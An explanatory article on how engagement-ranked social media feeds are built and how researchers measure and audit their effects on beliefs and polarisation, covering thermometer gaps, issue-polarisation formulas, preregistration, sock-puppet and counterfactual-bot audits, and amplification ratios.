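# Evaluating recommender systems for belief change and polarisation when value judgments are disputed

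## How feeds are ranked and what an evaluation must establish

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or news stories, for each user. Recommender systems run the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Most of them rely heavily on engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, reply, like or share. Critics suspect that feeds ranked this way change what people believe and push political camps apart. Finding out whether a given feed does so requires some computer science and a good deal of social science. Evaluating the feed also requires deciding which changes would be bad, and people disagree about that.

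### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

Large platforms build their feeds in broadly similar ways. *Better Feeds*, an expert report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), describes four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation uses a calculation that takes little compute to pick a small set of items that might interest the user, from possibly billions. Ranking gives each candidate a score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for other reasons, such as breaking up a run of posts from one source.

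Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how one feed is ranked. The system gathers posts from the friends, Pages and groups that a user has connected with, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Other models predict what the user will do with each post, and the system computes a relevance score and sorts the posts by it. The predictions are narrow. They include the chance that the user will scroll past the post, the chance that she will open the list of people who reacted to it, and how long she will stay on an outside website after clicking a link.

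To turn many predictions into one order, the platform needs a formula. The traditional one is a weighted sum:

score = (like weight × probability of a like) + (reply weight × probability of a reply) + (share weight × probability of a share) + …

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reconstructs the "meaningful social interactions" score that Facebook introduced in 2018. The score has this form, with a further adjustment for how close the user is to the poster. Machine learning models estimate the probabilities, and people set the weights by hand. Some systems instead train a neural network to produce the score directly, but Moehring and colleagues explain that designers must still decide first how much each kind of past behaviour is worth.

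A small example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. A user's candidate posts include a friend's hiking photographs, which she would probably enjoy, and a stranger's jibe at the party she votes for, which she might feel obliged to answer. Likes have a weight of 1 throughout.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if reply weight is 1 | Score if reply weight is 10 |
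|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's hiking photographs | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Stranger's jibe at her party | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The photographs rank first by a wide margin when the weights are equal, but the argument overtakes them once the reply weight passes 4, so it ranks first at a weight of 10. The user's tastes and predicted behaviour are the same in both cases.

Real weights have been at least this lopsided. Facebook at first weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, then cut the figure to 1.5 in 2020 after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation. The weight on comments stayed high. Narayanan thinks the cut probably just shifted the advantage to posts that provoke comments, though he adds that nobody outside the company can be sure. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the code that X published in August 2026 weights a reply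 ten times as heavily as a like. One reply still does not offset ten likes, because such weights multiply predicted probabilities, which are much smaller for rare actions.

Platforms rank feeds by engagement because every post on the screen produces feedback within seconds. A company may want revenue, loyal users or a healthier public debate, but those goals don't determine which post a computer should show a particular person right now. Engagement can be hard to interpret, however. People comment on things they like and on things they detest, so Moehring and colleagues class commenting by itself as an ambiguous signal. Researchers distinguish between stated preferences (what users say they want) and revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want). Users notice this gap too. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*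 (2026) clearly separated content that draws engagement from content that an ideal feed ought to put first.

### How ranking could change beliefs without anyone intending it

The weighted sum has no term for beliefs, but ranking could still affect them in several ways, the simplest being selection. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so ranking largely determines which posts users miss. A user whose feed favours crime stories may conclude that crime is rising even if every story is accurate.

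Repetition is a second way that feeds can change beliefs. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A system that finds posts similar to those a user has already engaged with will tend to show that user the same claims again. Re-ranking only partly reduces this repetition. For example, a limit on consecutive posts from one author does little to stop the same claim from appearing in posts by different authors.

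A temporary ranking can also have a lasting effect on what a user reads, because a ranked feed introduces her to accounts she did not know. If she follows one, its posts join the pool of candidates for her feed, and they will keep appearing even if she later switches to a chronological feed.

These routes combine in a feedback loop. According to Narayanan, most systems predict a user's engagement with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. A user who replies angrily to three posts about a subject therefore sees more posts about it, has more chances to reply, and produces more data suggesting that the subject engages her. Creators also track engagement. In discussing Fox News, Narayanan quotes a former social media producer who described deliberately posting divisive material because it drew comments. Such material then reaches people who never replied to anything. *Code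 of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that X's owner would not need to have a political slant programmed in, since it is enough for the model to have learned that anger keeps people on the platform. A further worry is that systems that learn by trial and reward over long periods could gain by making users easier to predict.

All of this is plausible but not established. The same loop could operate on posts about recipes or football. Prediction is also weak for individual users. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and users on TikTok with a little over 5%. He also warns against blaming either the algorithm or human nature alone, because the two produce the effects together and researchers are far from being able to observe the whole loop.

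An evaluation therefore has to compare the feed under test with a baseline, such as a chronological or random feed. The amplification of some kind of content is the difference in how often it appears in the two feeds. No baseline is neutral, though. A chronological feed favours accounts that post constantly, and accounts that already have a large audience keep their advantage in it.

### What might change in a person

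"Changing minds" can mean changing beliefs, attitudes, preferences or feelings towards groups of people. Suppose someone spends a month reading posts about immigration. She may come to believe that arrivals rose last year, which can be checked against official figures. Her attitude may become more favourable to stricter border controls, an evaluation that statistics alone can't settle. Her preferences, meaning what she wants, may change so that she now seeks out posts on the subject or is sick of it. She may also feel colder towards immigrants or people who vote for the other party.

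These need not change together. Accurate reporting could correct her belief about arrivals without changing her policy views. A stream of insults could sour her feelings about the other party's voters without changing her policy views either. An evaluation that tests only one of these outcomes does not show whether the others changed. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) counts at least twelve definitions of "polarisation" in the literature, and the choice of measure can determine the result.

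If a feed has changed a user's preferences, her later satisfaction with it is poor evidence that it served her well, because she is judging it by preferences it helped to form.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Evaluators can make three kinds of claim about a feed. An exposure claim says that the feed showed people more of X than the baseline feed would have. An exposure audit, which is a systematic check of what a feed shows, can support this claim. A causal claim says that showing X caused change Y in the people who saw it. This requires an experiment or another comparison that rules out rival explanations. A value claim says that Y is good or bad, which requires a standard and a reason for other people to accept that standard.

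The Stanford HAI article *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of X by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers surveyed 715 X users and placed each one on a standard scale of 19 basic human values, from humility to hedonism. They then used the same scale to score posts in each user's "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts the user chose, and "For You" feed, which the algorithm fills. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they clashed with the user's values than if they matched them.

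That is good evidence for an exposure claim, but it does not show that X polarises its users, which is a causal claim. The researchers compared the contents of feeds with a profile of each user. They did not change people's feeds to see whether their beliefs or feelings changed. Seeing posts that offend their values might harden users' views, acquaint them with the other side, or have no effect on them, and all three outcomes fit the data equally well.

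The study does not settle the value claim either. The mismatch is a fault if a feed ought to reflect what its user cares about, but some of it may be healthy if citizens ought to encounter views they dislike. The researchers built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by the values a user states, but one of them, Epstein, cautions that it could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes.

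The reverse inference can also be wrong. An experiment that finds no change in attitudes after a few weeks does not show that the feed was balanced. A feed that does change beliefs may improve them by replacing false ones with true ones.

### Whose judgment counts

People can agree on the effects of a ranking algorithm and still disagree about which feed is better. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an earlier study of Twitter (now X), found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected for them. Ranking by users' stated preferences instead reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it also risked reinforcing echo chambers. The choice between these feeds can depend on whether someone cares more about reducing hostility or about contact with opposing views.

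Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, list more than thirty values that bear on such choices, and many of them conflict, such as free expression and safety. Entertainment now may leave a user knowing less later, and what suits each individual may be bad for society. They drew up the list partly through a workshop of about forty people, almost all based in the United States, and added ethical traditions from elsewhere because they expected a US bias.

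The main stakeholders, meaning everyone with a claim on how a feed is judged, are these:

- users, who live with the feed and may want different things in the moment and on reflection;
- creators, from musicians to newspapers, whose reach and income depend on the ranking;
- platforms, which need the feed to pay for itself or otherwise be useful to them;
- political groups, which gain or lose audiences when the ranking changes;
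- regulators, who have to apply one rule to many companies;
- the wider public, including people who never open the app but share a country with those who do.

Suppose an experiment showed that a new ranking made people slightly warmer towards the other party and also cut the political news they read by a fifth. Many users might be relieved, but campaigners and newspapers would object, and a regulator might worry that people would know less when they voted.

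Ranking a feed unavoidably involves value judgments, because somebody has to set the weights. In the 2022 preprint of their paper, Stray and colleagues point out that a rule against promoting falsehoods does not determine which true stories a news recommender should promote. Leaving an engagement-based feed alone does not keep values out of it either. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) argues that engagement may itself favour certain individualistic values.

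### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and narrower claims

For years the public debate centred on two terms that blur these distinctions. In a filter bubble, a term the activist Eli Pariser popularised in 2011, the items a person sees conform to her existing preferences or beliefs. An echo chamber is an environment that reinforces the opinions of a group. Pappalardo and colleagues, who reviewed 144 articles on the effects of recommenders, apply the first term to individuals and the second to the whole system, and note that writers on social media often use the two interchangeably.

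Both phrases also suggest a cause before anyone has investigated it. A researcher who finds clusters of like-minded users in a platform's data cannot tell from the clusters alone whether the ranking produced them or whether people who already agreed followed one another. In the X study, the algorithm favoured posts at odds with users' values, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from a filter bubble.

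Researchers now tend to test narrower claims than "algorithms trap us in bubbles". A typical one might be that moving users from a chronological feed to an engagement-based one for six weeks lowers their warmth towards the other party by two points on a hundred-point scale. This claim specifies the feed, the baseline, the outcome and the period, and an experiment could show it to be false.

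## Choosing measures of belief change and polarisation

A claim that a feed lowers warmth towards the other party by two points depends on one survey question out of many that researchers could have asked. Beliefs, attitudes and feelings need not change together, so researchers have to decide before collecting data which of them to measure. They also have to choose a formula for summarising the answers, because two formulas can give opposite results from the same answers.

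### Feelings about the two sides

The usual measure of hostility is the feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. Each person's affective polarisation is then a subtraction, which researchers average across the sample:

affective polarisation = warmth towards own side − warmth towards the other side

The *Election 2024 Report* found that after the 2024 US election, Democrats rated fellow Democrats at 75.9, while Republicans rated Democrats at 30.3.

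How people rate a party can depend on whether the question asks about its politicians or its voters. *Vertical vs horizontal affective polarization* (Areal and Harteveld, 2024) separates the two, since someone can detest a party's leaders and get on well with neighbours who vote for it. People also use the rating scale differently, so one person's 30 may express the same feeling as another's 45. A change in one person's rating is therefore better evidence of a difference in feeling than a gap between two people's ratings.

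The gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other side can narrow because they warm to the other side or because they cool towards their own. A voter might rate her own side at 76 and the other side at 30, a gap of 46. One feed raises her rating of the other side to 40, while another lowers her rating of her own side to 66. The gap is 36 in both cases, so an evaluation that reports only the gap would score the two feeds as equally depolarising. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with altered feeds, the gap narrowed by 1.5 points because participants both warmed to the other side and cooled towards their own.

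People who worry about hostility would mostly welcome the first feed. The second is harder to judge, because the voter still dislikes her opponents just as much but is less attached to her own party. That might be healthy detachment or disgust with politics. The two components may also have different consequences. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems*, a comparison of measures in the Low Countries, found that dislike of the other group was associated with lower satisfaction with democracy. A wider gap was not, but it was associated with a stronger intention to vote. These correlations don't show that weakening people's attachment to their own party would make them less likely to vote, but they are a good reason to publish both components.

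Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring only warmth towards the other party, without subtracting it from warmth towards participants' own party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) does this. The result is easier to interpret, but it would look the same if participants had become warmer towards everyone.

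Social distance questions measure comfort with social contact instead of warmth of feeling. The Ranking Challenge asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The score is again the rating for the participant's own party minus the rating for the other party. These ratings are closer to behaviour than feeling thermometer ratings are, but the friend is hypothetical and people may not behave as they say they would.

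### Positions on issues

Issue polarisation needs a scale of positions, say from 0 (taxes should be much lower) to 10 (taxes should be much higher). Three formulas are common:

- issue distance = |average position of party B − average position of party A|
- variance = average of (each person's position − overall average)²
- sorting = correlation between position and party, with party A coded as 0 and party B as 1

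Suppose a country has four voters. Both members of party A hold position 3, and both members of party B hold position 7. A year later, A's members are at 1 and 5, and B's are at 5 and 9.

| Measure | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between party averages | 4 | 4 | No change |
| Variance of positions | 4 | 8 | More polarised |
| Correlation of position with party | 1 | 0.71 | Less polarised |

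In each party one member moved down by two points and the other moved up by two, so the party averages stayed at 3 and 7. Everyone started two points from the overall average of 5, which gives a variance of 4. Afterwards two people are four points away and two are at the average, so the variance is (16 + 0 + 0 + 16) ÷ 4 = 8. With two parties of equal size, the correlation between party and position equals the distance between the party averages divided by twice the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). It fell from 4 ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 to 4 ÷ (2 × 2.83), or about 0.71, because a person's party no longer determines their exact position, and one member of each party is now at 5.

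All three verdicts are correct, but they are relevant to different worries. Someone worried about deadlock between parties might look at the distance between averages. Variance is more relevant to someone worried about extreme opinions, and the correlation to someone worried that all other differences between people are coming to line up with party membership.

More elaborate formulas do not remove the choice. According to Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of models of opinion change, researchers agree on the two ends. Polarisation is at its highest when two equal camps sit at opposite ends of the scale, and at its lowest when everyone agrees. No standard measure ranks the cases in between. The review gives a family of scores that run from 0 to 1:

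score = (2^(1+α) ÷ length of scale) × sum over all pairs of positions i and j of [share at i^(1+α) × share at j × distance between i and j]

With α set to 0, this is twice the average distance between two randomly chosen people, divided by the length of the scale. A higher α gives extra weight to large clusters of people who agree. When α is 0, the score for the four voters rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but when α is 1 it stays at 0.4, because the new cluster in the middle exactly offsets the extremes moving apart. The formula doesn't include party, so it treats the two people at position 5 as one group.

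The distance between parties can also change when nobody has changed position. If the supporter of A at position 5 stops identifying with the party, A's average falls from 3 to 1 and its distance from the other party grows from 4 to 6. An experiment can prevent this by classifying people by the party they named at the start. A related measure is constraint, political scientists' term for the correlation between positions on different issues. It rises when people's views on taxes predict their views on immigration better than before.

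### Facts, priorities, violence and guesses about opponents

Factual accuracy is the outcome closest to belief in the strict sense. In the Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues gave participants five recent political headlines, two of which the researchers had altered to make them false, and asked which events had really happened. The obvious score is the share of right answers, but someone who calls every headline true would get 60%. A better formula is:

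discernment = share of true headlines accepted − share of false headlines accepted

If a headline quiz subtracts belief in false headlines from belief in true ones, a participant who believes every headline scores zero. The quiz still tests only whether people follow the news, and it could miss a false belief that the feed spreads, such as an exaggerated idea of how common burglary is. For beliefs about quantities, researchers can ask for an estimate and measure how far it is from the official figure. Some partisans may give the answer that flatters their side instead of the one they believe.

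Policy priorities are the issues people think deserve attention. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, asked participants to rank policy areas, then scored how much they prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. This score can change even if no one's position on any policy does. But it is ambiguous, since someone may rank immigration first because she wants more of it.

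Support for violence is hard to measure because it is rare. The Ranking Challenge used two questions with 101-point scales, one on whether it is ever acceptable to send threats to the other party's leaders and one on how far violence for political goals is justified. Most sincere answers lie near zero, so a feed can hardly lower them, and a few careless respondents can raise the average noticeably. Respondents may also interpret "violence" differently, since the word can cover anything from a shove to a bombing.

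The last kind of measure concerns what people think the other side thinks. Researchers ask members of party A how an average member of party B would answer a question, and compare the guess with B's real answers:

misperception = A's average guess about B − B's actual average answer

If A's members guess that B's support for violence is 40 out of 100 and it is actually 10, the misperception is 30 points. A feed full of threats from a noisy minority could raise the guess to 50 without increasing anyone's support for violence. As with the thermometer gap, researchers should report the guess and the actual level separately, because the misperception would also shrink if B's support for violence rose.

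### Single questions and indices

One survey answer is a noisy reading of an attitude. A respondent may misread the scale or be in a bad mood. Averaging several questions on the same subject cancels some of this noise. If k questions have an average correlation of r with one another, the reliability of their average, meaning the share of its variation that is not noise, is:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

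If questions correlate at 0.5 with each other, a single question has a reliability of 0.5 and the average of four has a reliability of 0.8. Feeds tend to have small effects, which are easier to detect with a more reliable measure.

The questions first need a common unit. For its polarisation index, the Ranking Challenge standardised each answer (written z below) by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, then combined thermometer and friendship questions:

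index = [(z of warmth to own side − z of warmth to other side) + (z of comfort with own-side friends − z of comfort with other-side friends)] ÷ 4

Researchers usually report the result as a standard deviation effect, which is the treated group's average minus the control group's average, divided by the control group's standard deviation.

Opposite movements can cancel out within an index, and the index's meaning depends on what it combines. Another index in the same experiment combined meaningful connections, useful learning, bad personal experiences and sightings of content that seemed bad for the world. A fall in that index could mean fewer good experiences or more bad ones. Researchers also have to choose how to weight the components. Gauthier and colleagues built most of their indices with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation in the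 answers. Those weights reflect how answers vary together, not how much each one matters to democracy.

### Asking in the feed or afterwards

Researchers can ask people questions in the feed, between posts, or in a survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues did both in a ten-day experiment on X, where they moved hostile and antidemocratic political posts down some people's feeds and added such posts to other people's feeds. Among people who saw fewer of these posts, warmth towards the other party was higher than in the control group by 3.24 points when measured in the feed and 2.11 points in the later survey. The margins of error overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that the effect fades. Among people who saw more of these posts, warmth was lower than in the control group by nearly the same amount in both measures, 2.56 points in the feed and 2.48 in the survey.

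The results for emotions were different. When asked in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale, but there was no significant difference afterwards. The researchers concluded that the emotional effect was probably short-lived. However, people in the feed rated how angry they felt at that moment, while the later survey asked how often they had felt angry over the previous week, on a five-point scale, so imperfect recall may have hidden a real difference.

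In-feed questions capture immediate reactions well, but only people who are scrolling can answer them. If a new ranking drives the angriest users away, the remaining answers will look calmer even though no one's feelings have changed. Response rates can also be low. The Ranking Challenge found no significant effects using in-feed questions, and Stray and colleagues suspect that too few people answered.

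Any survey may suffer from demand effects, which arise when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Piccardi and colleagues checked for this by asking whether the browser extension had affected people's experience of X. About 74% had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. Demand effects are therefore unlikely to explain the result, though people who did not notice the re-ranking could still have guessed the study's topic from repeated questions about the other party. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, participants had to switch feeds themselves, so the change could not be hidden, but they had no obvious way of knowing which political answer the researchers expected.

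### Preregistration and correction for many outcomes

With this many measures available, a researcher who tries them all will probably find an apparent effect. If a feed has no effect and she tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty outcomes it is about 64%.

Preregistration limits this freedom. Before seeing the results, and preferably before the experiment starts, researchers deposit a dated plan that lists the outcomes, the formulas, the comparisons and the rules for excluding participants. The plan limits their choices only where it is specific. The plan for the Ranking Challenge listed affective polarisation as a primary outcome but lacked a precise formula for combining the answers, so Stray and colleagues followed the standard method and disclosed the gap. The plan also mistakenly listed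 the friendship question as part of a measure of social trust, so they reported trust with and without it, and the effect was significant either way. Disclosures like these let readers see whether a conclusion depends on a decision the researchers made late.

Even when ten outcomes are planned in advance, each test adds a chance of a false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten outcomes a 5% threshold becomes 0.5% for each. The Ranking Challenge had ten primary outcomes and reports the fall in polarisation as significant at the 5% level, which by itself does not meet the corrected threshold. Bonferroni can be too strict when outcomes overlap, because the chances of error are then not independent. Other methods are less strict. Piccardi and colleagues report adjusted figures for their tests on emotions.

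An alternative is to run fewer tests. Gauthier and colleagues combined all their questions on policy and current news into one index and tested that. A team can also name a single primary outcome in advance and treat everything else as exploratory.

### What affective polarisation predicts

Many researchers study the thermometer gap because they expect hostile citizens to excuse attacks on democracy, or even violence. If the gap does not predict whether people excuse either, a feed that narrows it may make social life more pleasant without making politics safer.

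Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, tested the link directly in five experiments with a total of 12,341 people. Four used a trust game, in which Player 1 receives money and may send some to Player 2. The amount sent is tripled, and Player 2 decides how much to return. Every participant was Player 2 and believed that Player 1 supported the other party. Participants were randomly assigned to receive either a large share or nothing, three times in a row. The fifth experiment instead corrected mistaken ideas about the other party and asked people to think about a friend who belonged to it.

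Generous partners made participants much warmer towards the other party, a shift equivalent to reversing about three decades of rising hostility. Participants also became more comfortable with the idea of meeting the other party's supporters. Their support for democratic norms did not change, including on questions about partisan violence and concrete cases where breaking a norm would help their own side. Warmer feelings also did not change how participants judged their own member of Congress after seeing how that member had voted.

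Broockman and colleagues argue that a vague question with no context encourages people to answer from their feelings, whereas in a real political choice they also consider the economy, the candidates and the issues. Correlations between hostility and antidemocratic attitudes could therefore result partly from abstract survey questions.

Other American evidence mostly agrees. *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes* (Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2023) tested established ways of reducing hostility on 8,385 people. Scientific American reported that thinking of a friend from the other party, or correcting an exaggerated view of opponents, reduced polarisation without reducing antidemocratic attitudes, which included support for violence. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro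 and Chu) measured the two outcomes separately for 25 short interventions. Many reduced animosity, but only some reduced support for antidemocratic practices, according to the Niskanen Center's *How to reduce partisan animosity*, an interview with Robb Willer, one of the researchers. A review by Druckman, Green and Iyengar, *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, found little evidence of a direct link.

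Violence may have causes other than dislike of opponents. *Consequences of affective polarization* (Berntzen, Kelsall and Harteveld, 2023) reports no correlation in the United Kingdom and Norway between disliking opponents and supporting aggression against them.

*Affective polarization and democratic erosion* (2025) reports evidence on the other side, from an online experiment in Chile two weeks before a national plebiscite. The researchers primed some respondents to feel more hostile, and support for democracy fell strongly among them. This result conflicts with the American ones less than it may seem to, because Broockman and colleagues mainly succeeded in reducing hostility, and they acknowledge that increasing it might have different consequences. Party loyalties in Chile were also weak at the time, so opinions about democracy may have been less settled. The hostility in the Chilean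 experiment was short-lived, and it is unclear how long the loss of support lasted.

Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2024) take a middle position in *Partisan Hostility and American Democracy*. They find that partisanship shapes behaviour most when politicians send clear signals and when the issue is unlikely to affect people personally. The University of Rochester's account of the book adds that hostility alone probably won't bring down American democracy but could erode it over time. None of the short experiments can rule that out, because a pleasant game today does not undo any damage that twenty years of mutual dislike may have done to parties and institutions.

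If reversing three decades of hostility leaves support for democratic norms unchanged, a shift of one or two thermometer points is probably not evidence that a feed has made its users more democratic or less violent. Evaluators who care about those outcomes need to measure them directly. The American experiments also changed only feelings towards the other party, so they provide no evidence about a feed that makes people like their own party less.

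### Matching the measures to the feed

The choice of measures can change a study's conclusion. In a seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, moving users from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithm barely changed their partisanship or affective polarisation, but it shifted their policy priorities and views on current news by roughly 0.1 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If the researchers had measured only partisanship and affective polarisation, they would have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect.

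Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisanship and affective polarisation are rigid over short periods. Party loyalty often goes back decades, whereas many people have no fixed opinion about a criminal investigation that began last month. But rigidity can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues shifted thermometer ratings within ten days by changing how many hostile political posts people saw. The participants who switched feeds on X experienced a much broader change in content. The best outcome to measure therefore depends on both what the feed changes and how rigid the attitude is.

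An exposure audit can guide the choice of measures. If it finds that a feed shows twice as many crime stories as the baseline feed, the most sensitive outcomes would probably be people's estimates of the crime rate and where they rank crime among their priorities, followed by their positions on sentencing. If many of the stories blame the other party, researchers should also measure warmth towards its voters and report ratings of both sides separately. Party identification is worth measuring too, but it changes slowly, so a few weeks without movement in it would be weak evidence about the other measures. Researchers who expect it to change should plan to ask again after a year.

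## Auditing what a feed shows people

Outside auditors usually can't inspect a feed's ranking system, so they have to study what it shows people. This differs between users and changes with what each user does, so auditors have to collect feeds from many accounts over time.

### Four ways to observe a feed

Researchers can audit a feed with invented users called sock puppets. These are accounts run by software, which scrolls, watches or likes according to set rules and records what the platform recommends. Their great advantage is that researchers control how each account behaves. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. On each account, a language model played one of 14 invented Americans and decided how to respond to posts. Accounts with the same character followed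 the same instructions but gave X different signals of age, gender or location, so the researchers could attribute systematic differences between their feeds to those signals. Averaged over all 14 characters, the signals made almost no difference, though some characters' feeds did change.

Sock puppet audits typically go wrong because the accounts don't behave like real users. The instructions in that audit pushed each account to respond to at least one post in five, if only by opening the replies, which is far more often than most real users do. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* found that real users who searched for antivaccine content received more provaccine videos and fewer irrelevant ones than automated methods suggested.

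Sock puppets are cheaper than human participants but still take a lot of work. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating earlier audits for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). TikTok banned five of their accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the audit could not run. The researchers also requested the accounts' records from TikTok under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The watch histories in those records matched what the accounts had watched almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. An auditor who skipped this check might conclude that liking a video barely affects the feed, when TikTok may never have registered the likes.

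Real users can request the same records and donate them to researchers. Donated data show natural behaviour, often over long periods, but researchers cannot vary anything to see how the feed responds. They also have to find willing donors, who may not be typical. On sites where users pick from a list, a viewing history includes what they opened but not what they passed over. This matters less on TikTok, where each recommended video plays automatically.

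In browser capture, participants install an extension that copies the posts on their own home page, so researchers see a feed shaped by years of real use and can survey the person it belongs to. Researchers have to build the extension and pay participants. The main source of error is who takes part, since volunteers must use a desktop browser and be willing to let strangers record their feed. In the Twitter audit described below, 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national election survey.

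Platform logs cover every user and every post. A company can also randomly assign users to different feeds, as Twitter did for *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). This is easy for the company, but outsiders need its cooperation or a legal right of access. Morosini and colleagues consider platform-run experiments the strongest evidence about what an algorithm does, but note that they are rare and happen at the platform's discretion. The results outsiders see may therefore be a biased selection.

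### Separating the user's choices from the recommender's

Someone whose viewing history is full of partisan videos may have sought them out, or YouTube may have led her to them. To tell which, researchers need to know what she would have watched if she had only followed the recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment designed to estimate this.

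They started from the desktop browsing records of a representative panel of Americans. For each user they selected, four bots with separate accounts watched the same 60 videos from that user's history, which gave YouTube the same evidence about all four. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos the user had really watched. The other three, the counterfactual bots, stopped imitating her and followed simple rules. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the first 30 sidebar videos, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and subtracted:

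user's preference = partisanship of what the user watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

Suppose a user's videos average 0.20 on a scale where 0 is centrist, and the bot that follows the sidebar averages 0.12. The researchers attribute the difference of 0.08 to her own choices. A negative difference would mean the recommendations were more partisan than she was.

The experiment covered 125 users and deliberately over-represented heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare. On average, all three kinds of counterfactual bot ended up with less partisan videos than the real users had watched. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. A further experiment with mostly far-left viewers gave similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations had, if anything, a moderating effect.

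They also tested how quickly YouTube adapts when a user's tastes change. Bots that had watched a far-right user's videos switched to a centrist user's videos. Far-right recommendations had nearly disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

These results apply to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of borderline content, so they don't show that earlier fears were unfounded. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. More seriously, YouTube had already influenced the real user's history. If recommendations helped form her taste two years ago, the subtraction counts that taste as her own. The method therefore estimates what the recommender adds to present preferences, but it can't show where those preferences came from.

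### Amplification depends on the baseline

Many audits summarise their results as an amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = share of the tested feed that is content X ÷ share of the baseline feed that is content X

Suppose hostile posts fill 12% of the tested feed, 8% of a chronological feed and 15% of a random one. The tested feed's share is 1.5 times the chronological feed's (12 ÷ 8) and 0.8 times the random feed's (12 ÷ 15). Critics could correctly say that the algorithm amplifies hostility by half, and the platform could correctly reply that it reduces hostility by a fifth. This could happen if the random feed drew on the whole platform and the chronological feed only on accounts that users follow, which happened to be more civil. The chronological baseline helps show what ranking adds to users' choices of whom to follow, while the random baseline helps show whether the algorithm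 shields people from hostile posts across the platform.

Published ratios differ in their formulas as well as their baselines. Many are reported as percentage changes, so 1.5 becomes +50%. The ratio in Twitter's own study compares reach, meaning how likely a user in each group was to see a given set of tweets. Reach can rise just because a ranked feed keeps people scrolling longer, even if the mix of tweets stays the same.

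Morosini and colleagues compared X's "For You" feed with its chronological "Following" feed. They found that "For You" amplified toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts, while left-leaning posts showed no significant amplification overall. They warn that the two feeds draw on different pools of posts, because "For You" includes accounts the user doesn't follow. Their amplification ratio therefore measures the whole effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of ranking.

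*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), another sock-puppet audit of X, compared how often left-leaning or right-leaning test accounts saw a given author with how often politically balanced test accounts did. It did not use a chronological feed. The comparison measures how far X tailors "For You" to a user's politics, so an author whom the algorithm promoted equally to everyone would show no amplification. The formula adds 1 to both frequencies before dividing, which avoids division by zero but shrinks the ratio for authors who rarely appear. For example, an author seen 2 times per thousand tweets by left-leaning accounts and 0.5 times by balanced ones would get a ratio of 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 instead of 4.

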